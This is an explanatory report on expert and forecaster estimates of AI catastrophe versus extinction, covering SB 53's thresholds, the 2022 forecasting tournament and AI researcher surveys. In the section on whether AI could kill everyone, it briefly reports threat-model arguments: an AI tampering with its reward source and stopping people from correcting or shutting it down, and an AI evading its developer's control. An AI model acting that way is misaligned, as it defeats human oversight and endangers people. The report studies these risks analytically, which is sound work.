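# How expected AI harm divides between disasters humanity survives and outcomes it cannot undo

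## What separates a survivable AI disaster from an irreversible one?

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), describes AI harms of very different scales. It begins with the more than 1,000 cases in the AI Incident Database, which include self-driving car crashes and biased hiring software. The most severe harms it covers are hypothetical events in which AI systems kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. Disasters between these extremes could kill millions or even billions of people but still leave humanity able to rebuild.

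Researchers ask panels of experts and experienced forecasters to estimate the probability of outcomes in the upper part of this range. They usually ask for separate figures, such as one for a disaster that kills a large share of humanity and another for extinction. The difference matters because people can learn from a disaster they survive. Grey and Segerie conclude that irreversible risks call for prevention, since nobody gets a second attempt. Irreversible outcomes still may not make up most of the expected harm from AI, because they may be much less likely than survivable ones, and how much worse they are is disputed.

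### Levels of severity

"Catastrophic" has no fixed size in this field. One of the lowest lines is in a California law, Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025. It obliges large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". In the enacted text, as AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) gives it, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only three kinds of incident qualify:

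- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill's threshold of 50 people is arbitrary, and an earlier draft set it at more than 100, according to a California Assembly analysis. Fifty-one serious injuries are enough to meet the definition, even if no one dies. The definition has no upper limit, so human extinction caused by an escaped model would fall into the same category as a chemical attack that seriously injures 51 people. Harm that builds up gradually across millions of users falls outside the definition, because no single incident causes that harm.

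California is now implementing SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to do so, notes that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The tougher measures in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which include a state power to order emergency shutdowns, are only recommendations so far. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, but that review concerns which models and companies the law covers and does not cover the 50-person threshold.

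The next level up is a million deaths. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk on a five-point scale of harm. The top rating, "catastrophic", could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible loss on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms. An expert who gave a high probability of "catastrophic" harm from false information may therefore not have been thinking of deaths. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets a similar threshold, with several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as examples.

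Forecasters tend to set the threshold far higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. With a world population of about 8 billion, that is more than 800 million deaths, 16 million times the California figure. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people, and the same death toll today would fall far short of the threshold. From here on, "catastrophe" has the forecasters' meaning unless a source sets its own threshold.

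Extinction is at the top of the scale. It usually means the death of every human, but a large forecasting tournament in 2022 used a slightly looser definition, a fall in the world population to below 5,000.

### Deaths and reversibility

A disaster's death toll does not always indicate whether humanity can recover from it. Ranking disasters by death toll is therefore misleading, because it makes extinction look like only a larger version of the disasters ranked below it.

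Suppose an engineered pandemic killed a billion people. It would be the worst event in recorded history, but about seven billion people would survive, roughly the population of 2011, with most of their knowledge and machinery. They could very probably recover. If AI systems instead came to run the economy, the armies and the governments, and humans could never take those powers back, few people or none might die, but humanity would have lost the ability to shape its future. This is called permanent disempowerment. It would be harder to reverse than the pandemic, even if it killed far fewer people.

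The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Existential Risks* (2002), an early classification of risks. He called a risk "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it annihilates them or cripples them irreversibly. For a single person, death and a lifetime prison sentence are both terminal. By analogy, permanent disempowerment by AI would be terminal for humanity even if people survived.

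*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives a later definition that became the standard one. It defines an existential risk as one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end or drastically and permanently ruin its chances of developing in a desirable way. The paper classifies risks by scope, from one person to nearly all future generations, and by severity, from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. Existential risks are those that are crushing in severity and affect nearly all future generations. They include extinction and several futures in which people survive, such as a collapse without recovery.

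In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. Its three forms are extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an inescapable dystopia.

Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will stop supporting life, so "extinction" alone is not enough to define an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the catastrophe is dying out early. AI also makes it less clear what counts as extinction. According to Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its species, and Ord also leaves room for successors to *Homo sapiens*. On a strict reading, humanity might not count as extinct even if AI systems had replaced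 every human, and whether this was an existential catastrophe would depend on what those systems were like. Forecasters avoid this problem by counting how many humans survive.

Forecasters have a good practical reason to define catastrophe by deaths, because anyone can check after five years whether a tenth of the population has died, but not whether a loss of control is permanent. But counting deaths can miss disempowerment altogether. Chin treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, which works because Chin also counts severe disruption of the global order as catastrophic. It doesn't work under the forecasters' definition, by which a bloodless takeover would be an existential catastrophe but not a catastrophe. Mortality figures therefore capture only part of the irreversible tail of the distribution of harm, which consists of extinction, permanent disempowerment and unrecovered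 collapse.

### Expected harm

Analysts compare a likely small disaster with an unlikely huge one by calculating expected harm. They multiply each possible outcome's probability by its harm and add up the results. A 10% chance of 1,000 deaths comes to 100 expected deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of 8 billion deaths comes to 8,000, or 80 times as many, even though the second disaster is 100,000 times less likely.

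The figure of 8,000 deaths in this example could never be the actual toll, because either nobody dies or everybody does. The result also depends on the tiny probability. If the true chance is one in 100 million, the expected toll drops to 80 and the small disaster becomes the more serious of the two. Hardly anyone can tell that chance apart from the one used in the example by judgment.

Forecasters seldom state a probability for an exact death toll. They state an exceedance probability, the chance that the toll passes a given line. If D is the number of deaths, this is P(D > x), and it can only fall or stay level as x grows. The expected number of deaths is the area under the whole curve:

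E[D] = ∫ P(D > x) dx, with x running from zero upwards.

If there is a 9% chance of exactly 1,000 deaths, a 1% chance of exactly 10,000, and otherwise none, the expected number of deaths is 90 + 100 = 190. The curve gives the same total, because the 10% chance of the first 1,000 deaths contributes 100 and the 1% chance of the further 9,000 contributes 90. It is easy to mistakenly add 10% of 1,000 to 1% of 10,000, which gives 200 because it counts the first 1,000 deaths in the larger event twice.

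The same mistake is possible with real forecasts. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction would meet that definition unless humanity died out slowly, so the 20% already includes the 6%, which leaves 14% for a catastrophe with survivors. The median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of accurate short-run forecasts) gave 9% and 1%, which leaves 8%.

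The subtraction makes sense only if both figures concern the same causes and the same period. Even then, the remainder includes everything from 800 million deaths to a world with a few thousand people left, and humanity would never recover from some of these outcomes. The 14% is therefore closer to an upper limit on recoverable catastrophes of this size than to an estimate of them. It excludes disasters that kill fewer than a tenth of humanity.

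### Medians, means and the price of a life

A panel's forecast summarizes many people's answers, and the choice of summary can change the result severalfold. If five forecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 40%, their median (the middle answer) is 1% and their mean (the average) is about 9%. With 8 billion lives at stake, the median gives 80 million expected deaths and the mean about 740 million.

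The median stays the same whether the most worried forecaster answers 6% or 90%, which protects it from careless replies but also discards information. There is a case for using the mean to calculate expected harm, because it gives exactly the average of the five forecasters' own expected tolls, but one extreme answer can dominate it. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians and MIT reports means, so a gap between their results may not reflect any difference in what the experts believe. Another reason the 14% above is approximate is that it subtracts one median from another, and the forecaster with the median answer on catastrophe may not be the one with the median answer on extinction.

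Economists put deaths and financial losses in a common unit using the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay to reduce small risks of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 100,000 people will each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, they will pay $10 million in total to prevent one expected death. At that illustrative price, SB 53's $1 billion equals 100 deaths, not far from its 50-person threshold. MIT's $100 billion equals 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the one million deaths treated as equally catastrophic on its scale. A threshold that either deaths or dollars can meet may therefore group together events of very different severity. The method is also limited for the largest disasters because it is based on what living people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, which leaves out future generations.

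Whether most of the expected harm from AI comes from present-day harms, survivable catastrophes or irreversible outcomes depends on how likely each level is and how much worse it is than the one below. Irreversible outcomes include some that kill few people. If we count only deaths, extinction is about ten times as bad as a catastrophe that barely passes the 10% threshold, and a permanent disempowerment that kills no one counts as no harm. Anyone who also counts the loss of all later generations will rate extinction as far worse than that, and will count disempowerment as a harm too.

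## What did the 2022 forecasting tournament find?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months forecasting and debating threats to humanity. They gave separate probabilities for an AI catastrophe and for extinction by AI, which together indicate how likely they thought such a catastrophe was to cause extinction.

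Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the project in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Before the project, the best-known estimates of existential risk were the personal estimates of one philosopher, Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*. Karger could find no systematic survey covering all the main risks.

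The Forecasting Research Institute counted 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the participants. Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI, and they were not a random sample of their field. About 42% of all the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry that AI could cause human extinction. Those figures come from the full report, which a reader quotes in the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

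The tournament ran from June to October in four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged these into mixed teams, which argued and revised again.
4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and made final changes.

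Every participant had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Participants explained their answers at every stage, writing more than five million words in total, and the organizers gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other to change its views much. The gap between the groups' final answers is therefore hard to explain by arguments that one side had never heard. In a later Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk also converged little.

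### How to reward a forecast about 2100

In an ordinary tournament, the organizers wait for the outcome and pay whoever came closest. They often measure this with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). This doesn't work for extinction by 2100, because most participants will never see the question settled, and if humanity does go extinct, nobody will be alive to receive the prize. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give slow feedback as one reason ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk.

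For questions beyond 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version. Organizers recruit forecasters with strong records, split them into two groups that cannot communicate with each other, and ask each person to predict the other group's median. Closer predictions earn more. If you expect the other group to research the question carefully and answer honestly, your best strategy is to do the same, because that is the best way to predict their answers.

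Forecasters who are rewarded for matching answers might all settle on a lazy one. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Once everyone expects one of these answers, nobody gains by giving a different one. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modeling, and expect that their own modeling would lead them to the same number, 500 million is the only answer that can win.

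The paper also gives a formal model. A forecaster submits f, the truth is θ, and the other forecasters' average is f̄. The forecaster's payoff is

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e),

where α measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize, and C(e) is the cost of making an effort e. The best answer is an average of the forecaster's own estimate and their guess at f̄, weighted by α and π. When the forecaster thinks the others are unbiased, those two numbers are the same, and honesty pays. When they differ, it doesn't. With α equal to π, someone who believes the chance of extinction is 0.1% but expects the others to say 5% will report 2.55%.

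The method can also fail if friends in different groups collude, or if a forecaster ignores good evidence that the other group is unlikely to have seen. Large groups reduce the second problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

The 2022 tournament used a different version of reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. This removed the motive to shift their own forecasts toward the crowd's. But the reciprocal score depended only on their predictions about other people, so it did not directly reward the accuracy of their own forecasts.

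Karger and colleagues had tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve within a month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to one of three groups. The first competed for prizes based on ordinary accuracy, the second competed on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. On the main measure, a standardized error where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with ordinary scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the lottery. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring on a second measure that used each person's full range of estimates. It therefore seems to motivate people about as well as an ordinary prize on questions that resolve within weeks. The experiment didn't test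 whether people who predict each other well can also predict the year 2100.

### The forecasts for AI

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts below. The extinction share, calculated for this report, is the median probability of extinction divided by the median probability of catastrophe.

| Group | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
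| Superforecasters | AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters | AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction share | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI experts | AI catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts | AI extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI experts | Extinction share | 6% | 22% | 25% |

Both groups thought an AI catastrophe with survivors was several times more likely by 2100 than extinction. Subtracting each group's median forecast for extinction from its median for catastrophe gives a chance of a survivable catastrophe of about 1.75% for superforecasters and 9% for AI experts. The split in expected deaths also depends on how many people the survivable catastrophes would kill.

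The experts' probability of extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about whether an AI catastrophe will happen. The experts' probability of catastrophe is 5.6 times the superforecasters', while the share of that probability they assign to extinction is only 1.4 times as large. Multiplying the two ratios gives the roughly eightfold gap.

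The forecasts for nuclear war show the opposite pattern. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, nuclear experts gave an 8% chance of catastrophe and a 0.55% chance of extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 4% and 0.074%. The experts' estimate for catastrophe was twice as high, but extinction made up 7% of their catastrophe risk, nearly four times the superforecasters' 2%. The institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, than about the chance of a nuclear conflict.

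### How often would a catastrophe be total?

Among the major man-made risks in the tournament, AI stands out for its extinction share. These are the superforecasters' medians for 2100, again from Hadshar, with the shares worked out from them:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
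| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Asteroids, solar flares and other non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

(The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament. The institute's funders worried that open discussion of engineered pathogens could spread dangerous information.)

Superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone.

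For AI, extinction's share of catastrophe risk also rises with the horizon, from 1% by 2030 to 18% by 2100 among superforecasters. Because the forecasts are cumulative, the 2100 figure includes the earlier years, when the share was low. Between 2050 and 2100, the superforecasters' probability of catastrophe rises by 1.4 percentage points and their probability of extinction by 0.35, which implies a share of 25% for that half-century. The same calculation gives 27% for the AI experts. The two groups differed widely on how likely a late-century AI catastrophe was, but they seem to have roughly agreed on how likely such a catastrophe would be to cause extinction.

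A likely explanation is that an AI catastrophe before 2030 would have to come from fairly limited systems, perhaps ones that helped people make a weapon. Killing everyone would probably take an AI that could act on its own and overcome resistance, and participants expected such an AI to arrive later, if at all.

Dividing one median by another is as rough as subtracting them. If three forecasters give 1%, 2% and 10% for catastrophe and, in the same order, 0.5%, 0.02% and 0.1% for extinction, the medians are 2% and 0.1%, and their ratio is 5%. But extinction's share of the catastrophe risk is 50% for the first forecaster and 1% for the other two.

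The 2030 share is the least reliable because it depends on a median forecast of one in a million (0.0001%). If the median had been one in 100,000, the share would have been 10% instead of 1%. Karger acknowledged to Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

Extinction made up a smaller share of the probability of catastrophe among people who did best at reciprocal scoring. The top fifth of superforecasters, 16 people, put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1.82% and of extinction at 0.088%, a share of about 5%. Their probability of catastrophe was close to that of superforecasters in general, but their probability of extinction was less than a quarter as high. The top fifth of AI experts gave 3% and 0.24%, a share of 8%, though that group had only five members. Among the 16 superforecasters, the share was 10% by 2030,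 0.4% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, which looks more like noise than a trend.

If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the future, 5% deserves more weight than 18%, but there are reasons to doubt that link. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and did no better at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. According to the 2025 journal article, the people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was. That mistake lowers a reciprocal score whether or not the person is right about AI, so choosing the highest scorers tends to remove the most worried participants.

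### Could AI kill everyone?

Each team summarized its members' arguments, and the institute's staff picked out the most frequent and influential ones. The summaries are an imperfect record because some participants wrote much more than others and some reasons were never written down.

One team thought the most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. Another team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps 10,000 belong to peoples who have no contact with the wider world. Finding them all would take an AI a great deal of effort and gain it very little. One team compared people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea to raccoons, which a hostile AI would have no reason to exterminate because they pose no threat to it.

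Participants also expected humans to fight back. An AI that wanted to replace humanity would first need chips, mines and robot factories, and while acquiring them it would face the armed forces of the United States, China, Russia and other nuclear powers. AI might also strengthen defenses, for instance by making it easier to develop countermeasures to an engineered disease. Some participants doubted that an AI would want people dead at all. It might prefer to control them as a resource, or look for raw materials in space, which has far more of them.

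Participants on the other side described several reasons why an AI without any malice might still kill everyone. For example, an AI trained to maximize a reward might find it easier to tamper with the source of the reward than to do the task. People who noticed would want to correct it or switch it off, and an AI able to foresee this would have a motive to make sure they couldn't.

In other scenarios, people die as a side effect. An AI might lower atmospheric oxygen to stop metal from corroding, cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or turn all available matter into computing hardware. Rival AI systems might wipe out humanity while fighting over resources. On the logistics, some participants replied that an advanced AI could develop technologies nobody has thought of yet.

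The argument that remote populations would survive is strong if an AI attacks only the people who threaten it, and fairly strong for nuclear weapons or a pandemic, which may never reach an isolated village. It is much weaker if people die as a side effect of an AI changing the environment. An AI that changed the atmosphere could kill people in the Sahara without having to find them. Humans have driven many species extinct by destroying their habitat, without hunting down the last survivors. How likely an AI catastrophe is to kill everyone therefore depends largely on whether an AI could and would change the environment on that scale, which participants in 2022 could only speculate about.

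Even where the remote-population argument holds, it is only a reason to expect survivors, and 10,000 people in scattered villages might never rebuild.

### If artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070

AI experts and superforecasters disagreed less about when advanced AI would arrive than about what it would do. Karger tells Rodriguez and Harris that the experts expected an advanced system, defined by a long list of capabilities, in 2046 and the superforecasters expected it in 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

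In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. They defined AGI as AI that can cheaply and fully replace human labor, or that transforms the world to a comparable degree. On that assumption, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. Without the assumption, the same 78 people had given a median of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100. Among the little over 20 AI experts who answered, the median for 2100 was 2% without the assumption and 6% with it. Their median for 2200 with the assumption was 7%.

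Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecast, but this may overstate the effect because the wording changed. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about the probability of "human extinction" and named no cause. Superforecasters had already given 1% for extinction from all causes by 2100. If some of them took the later question to include all causes, part of the increase is unrelated to AGI.

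Taken at face value, the answers suggest that timing explains only a little of the disagreement. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption that AGI would arrive by 2070, and still six times as high with it. Most superforecasters who granted that assumption still thought humanity was very likely to survive the century.

Participants made their final updates on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a few of them again in May 2023, after the much stronger GPT-4 came out, and they mostly kept their old answers, according to a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten that a reader quotes under Hadshar's summary. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between beliefs about existential risk and accuracy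 on the short-run questions that have since resolved, so those results have not settled which group to believe. Researchers have also put similar questions to newer panels, whose answers are a better guide to current opinion.

### Where participants would spend money

In surveys before and after the tournament, participants said how they would divide three things among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending money on preventing catastrophes. Experts gave AI the largest share every time. Superforecasters did too, except in the survey after the tournament, when they gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI.

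Hadshar suggests that these people put AI at the top of the list, even though they gave it only a 0.38% chance of causing extinction, because they thought it was underfunded. The $10,000 and the 100 researchers would add to what the world already does, so there is more reason to direct them to a neglected problem, whereas the $50 billion would start from nothing.

Superforecasters' final answers to the two questions may also have differed because of the wording. The $10,000 was for avoiding "X-risk" (existential risk), and the $50 billion was for avoiding catastrophic risk. Superforecasters thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction but less likely to cause a catastrophe, so their final answers match their forecasts. This can't be the whole explanation, because before the tournament they had put AI first for the $50 billion as well.

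## Do surveys of AI researchers tell extremely bad outcomes apart from extinction?

Only about 30 AI specialists took part in the 2022 tournament, while surveys have reached thousands of AI researchers. Answers to the best-known survey give a rough probability for outcomes that humanity could not undo. Headlines reported the result as a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity, but the survey had no question about extinction alone. It also included no question about the probability of a disaster that humanity survives, so its answers cannot show how expected harm divides between survivable disasters and outcomes that humanity could not undo.

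### The wording from 2016 to 2023

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results were not yet out when she wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods in October 2025.

The 2016 survey had one question about how badly things might go, and AI Impacts kept it in later rounds. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (AI Impacts, 2023) gives the full text. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five descriptions of its overall impact on humanity "in the long run", from "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

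The median researcher in 2016 gave the worst category 5%. It was hard to say what that 5% referred to, because extinction was only an example. Some researchers could have been thinking of a permanent dictatorship, or of a war that killed a billion people. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, calls the wording ambiguous in retrospect and explains that this was why the 2022 survey had two new questions. A third followed in 2023. All three concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differ in cause and horizon:

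- The any-cause question is about the probability that future AI advances will bring this about, with no time limit.
- The loss-of-control question is about the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will bring it about, also with no time limit.
- The 100-year question has the same wording as the any-cause question, plus the words "within the next 100 years".

Respondents did not have to assume for any of these questions that high-level machine intelligence would ever exist. AI Impacts made the outcome broader than extinction because Grace also wanted to count futures that would effectively be the end of humanity even if some people were still alive.

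In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals took the survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal two years later as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Nearly everyone answered the general question, and each person also got one of the three direct questions, chosen at random.

| Question in 2023 | Assumes high-level machine intelligence | Horizon | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
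|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Yes | The long run | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | No | None stated | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, loss of control | No | None stated | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, 100 years | No | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

(In one passage the paper describes the last column for the direct questions as "greater than" 10%. That can't be right, because if 51% of people had answered above 10% on the loss-of-control question, its median would have been above 10% too.)

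The means are higher than the medians. The mean was 9% for extremely bad outcomes and 16.2% for the any-cause question. The 16.2% figure comes from the 2024 preprint of the same paper by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). It is more than three times the median, so using the mean instead of the median would roughly triple an expected-harm estimate.

The median probability that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in all three survey rounds, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But AI Impacts found that the share of researchers who gave such outcomes at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

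### Did "extremely bad" mean extinction?

Grace and colleagues noticed that researchers gave similar answers to the direct questions and the general one. They suggest this might mean that most of the extremely bad outcomes researchers imagined were extinction or something similarly permanent. Grace had drawn the same conclusion in 2022, when the median answers to the two direct questions were 5% and 10%.

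Extinction and permanent disempowerment are among the extremely bad outcomes, so their probability can't exceed the probability of all extremely bad outcomes. If researchers had mostly been thinking of lesser disasters when they gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% probability, their answers should have dropped well below 5% when they were asked about extinction or disempowerment. The answers didn't drop, so lesser disasters must have made up little of the original 5%.

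This is real evidence, and it appeared in both years and with every version of the direct question. But the answers are inconsistent, because the mean rose from 9% for all extremely bad outcomes to 16.2% for what should be only a part of them.

AI Impacts picked the 1,321 people who got the any-cause question at random from the whole group, so their average on the general question should also have been close to 9%. The gap therefore can't be explained by that question having gone to more worried people. A difference in wording makes the gap even harder to explain. The general question told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and the direct questions did not, so answers to the direct questions should, if anything, have been lower. For example, a researcher who thinks such machines have an 80% chance of ever existing, gives extinction a 10% chance if they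 do, and sees no danger from AI otherwise should answer 10% with the assumption and 8% without it.

One possible explanation is the format. In the general question, respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, and someone with no firm opinion might start from about 20% each and adjust. A direct question asks for a single probability, so an unsure person might start from 50%. Another possibility is that some researchers don't regard disempowerment as extremely bad. A researcher who thinks machines might run the world well after humans lose control could put that future under "on balance bad", or even "on balance good", and still count it when a question names disempowerment. The 2022 answers easily allow for this, since respondents gave "on balance bad" an average of 17% and "extremely bad" 14%. If many respondents did this, the direct questions weren't measuring a part of the "extremely bad"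 category, and the close match between the medians would be little evidence of what that category contained.

Matching medians are weak evidence that each researcher's two answers match. Three researchers could give extremely bad outcomes probabilities of 2%, 5% and 30%, and extinction or disempowerment 2%, 5% and 6%. Both medians would be 5%, even though the third researcher put 24 percentage points on other extremely bad outcomes. Comparing each person's answers to the two questions is a better test, and anyone can do it with the anonymized responses AI Impacts has published.

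The medians also depend on respondents' preference for round numbers. Grace reports that in 2022 a quarter of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a 0% chance and 48% gave them at least 10%, which leaves only about a quarter in between. A small change in opinion can therefore move the median a lot. In 2023, for example, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% on the any-cause question, where the median was 5%, and 51% did so on the loss-of-control question, where the median was 10%.

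Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the loss-of-control question should have had the lower median. It had the higher one in 2022 as well. Grace attributed this at the time to different people having answered the two questions and to the median being close to the dividing line between 5% and 10%. That is probably right. With samples of the 2023 size, a gap of four percentage points would appear about one time in ten even if the wording made no difference.

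The example in brackets may also have led researchers who read "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" to think of extinction. The authors would then be right that respondents had extinction in mind, but partly because of the survey's wording. Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013, had "existential catastrophe" in the brackets instead. That term includes permanent disempowerment, but only readers who know the definition would take it that way. A survey could test how much the example matters by giving some people extinction as the example, others a war with a billion deaths, and others no example.

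Other parts of the 2023 survey show how much wording can matter. Researchers put a 50% chance on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. Doing all tasks and doing all jobs are nearly the same achievement, so if that change in wording can shift an answer by 69 years, two questions about the end of humanity could easily get similar medians by accident.

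AI Impacts has since become more cautious. Grace now thinks one of the survey's main weaknesses is that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low. Some respondents commented on other kinds of disaster, and in Grace's experience AI researchers more often express concern about issues other than extinction. Many researchers probably did have something irreversible in mind, but the survey results don't establish whether they expected everyone to die.

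### Why subtraction fails

Forecasters in the tournament estimated catastrophe and extinction separately and in the same format, so subtracting extinction from catastrophe gave at least a rough figure for catastrophes with survivors. The same subtraction gives meaningless results for the 2023 survey. Subtracting the 16.2% mean for extinction or disempowerment from the 9% mean for extremely bad outcomes leaves −7.2%. With medians, the remainder is zero for the any-cause question and −5% for the loss-of-control question.

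Even perfectly consistent answers wouldn't solve the problem, because the general question is about AI's overall impact in the long run. Suppose someone uses AI to design a virus that kills a billion people. The survivors recover, and over the following centuries AI ends most disease and poverty. This is a catastrophe by the forecasters' definition, yet a researcher could reasonably call AI's overall impact "extremely good". The answers can therefore leave out a survivable disaster because later benefits outweigh it, while a permanent dictatorship could count as "extremely bad" without killing anyone.

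The closest the survey came to survivable harms was a list of eleven scenarios. AI Impacts asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each one deserved over the next thirty years. These are the shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme" for the five that worried them most:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI spreads false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
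| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario might worry people because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. Expected harm also combines likelihood and severity, so a rating of concern is a little like a rough estimate of it. But the scale ran only from "no concern" to "extreme concern", so someone who thinks the expected harm from engineered viruses is a thousand times that from deepfakes could still give both the top rating.

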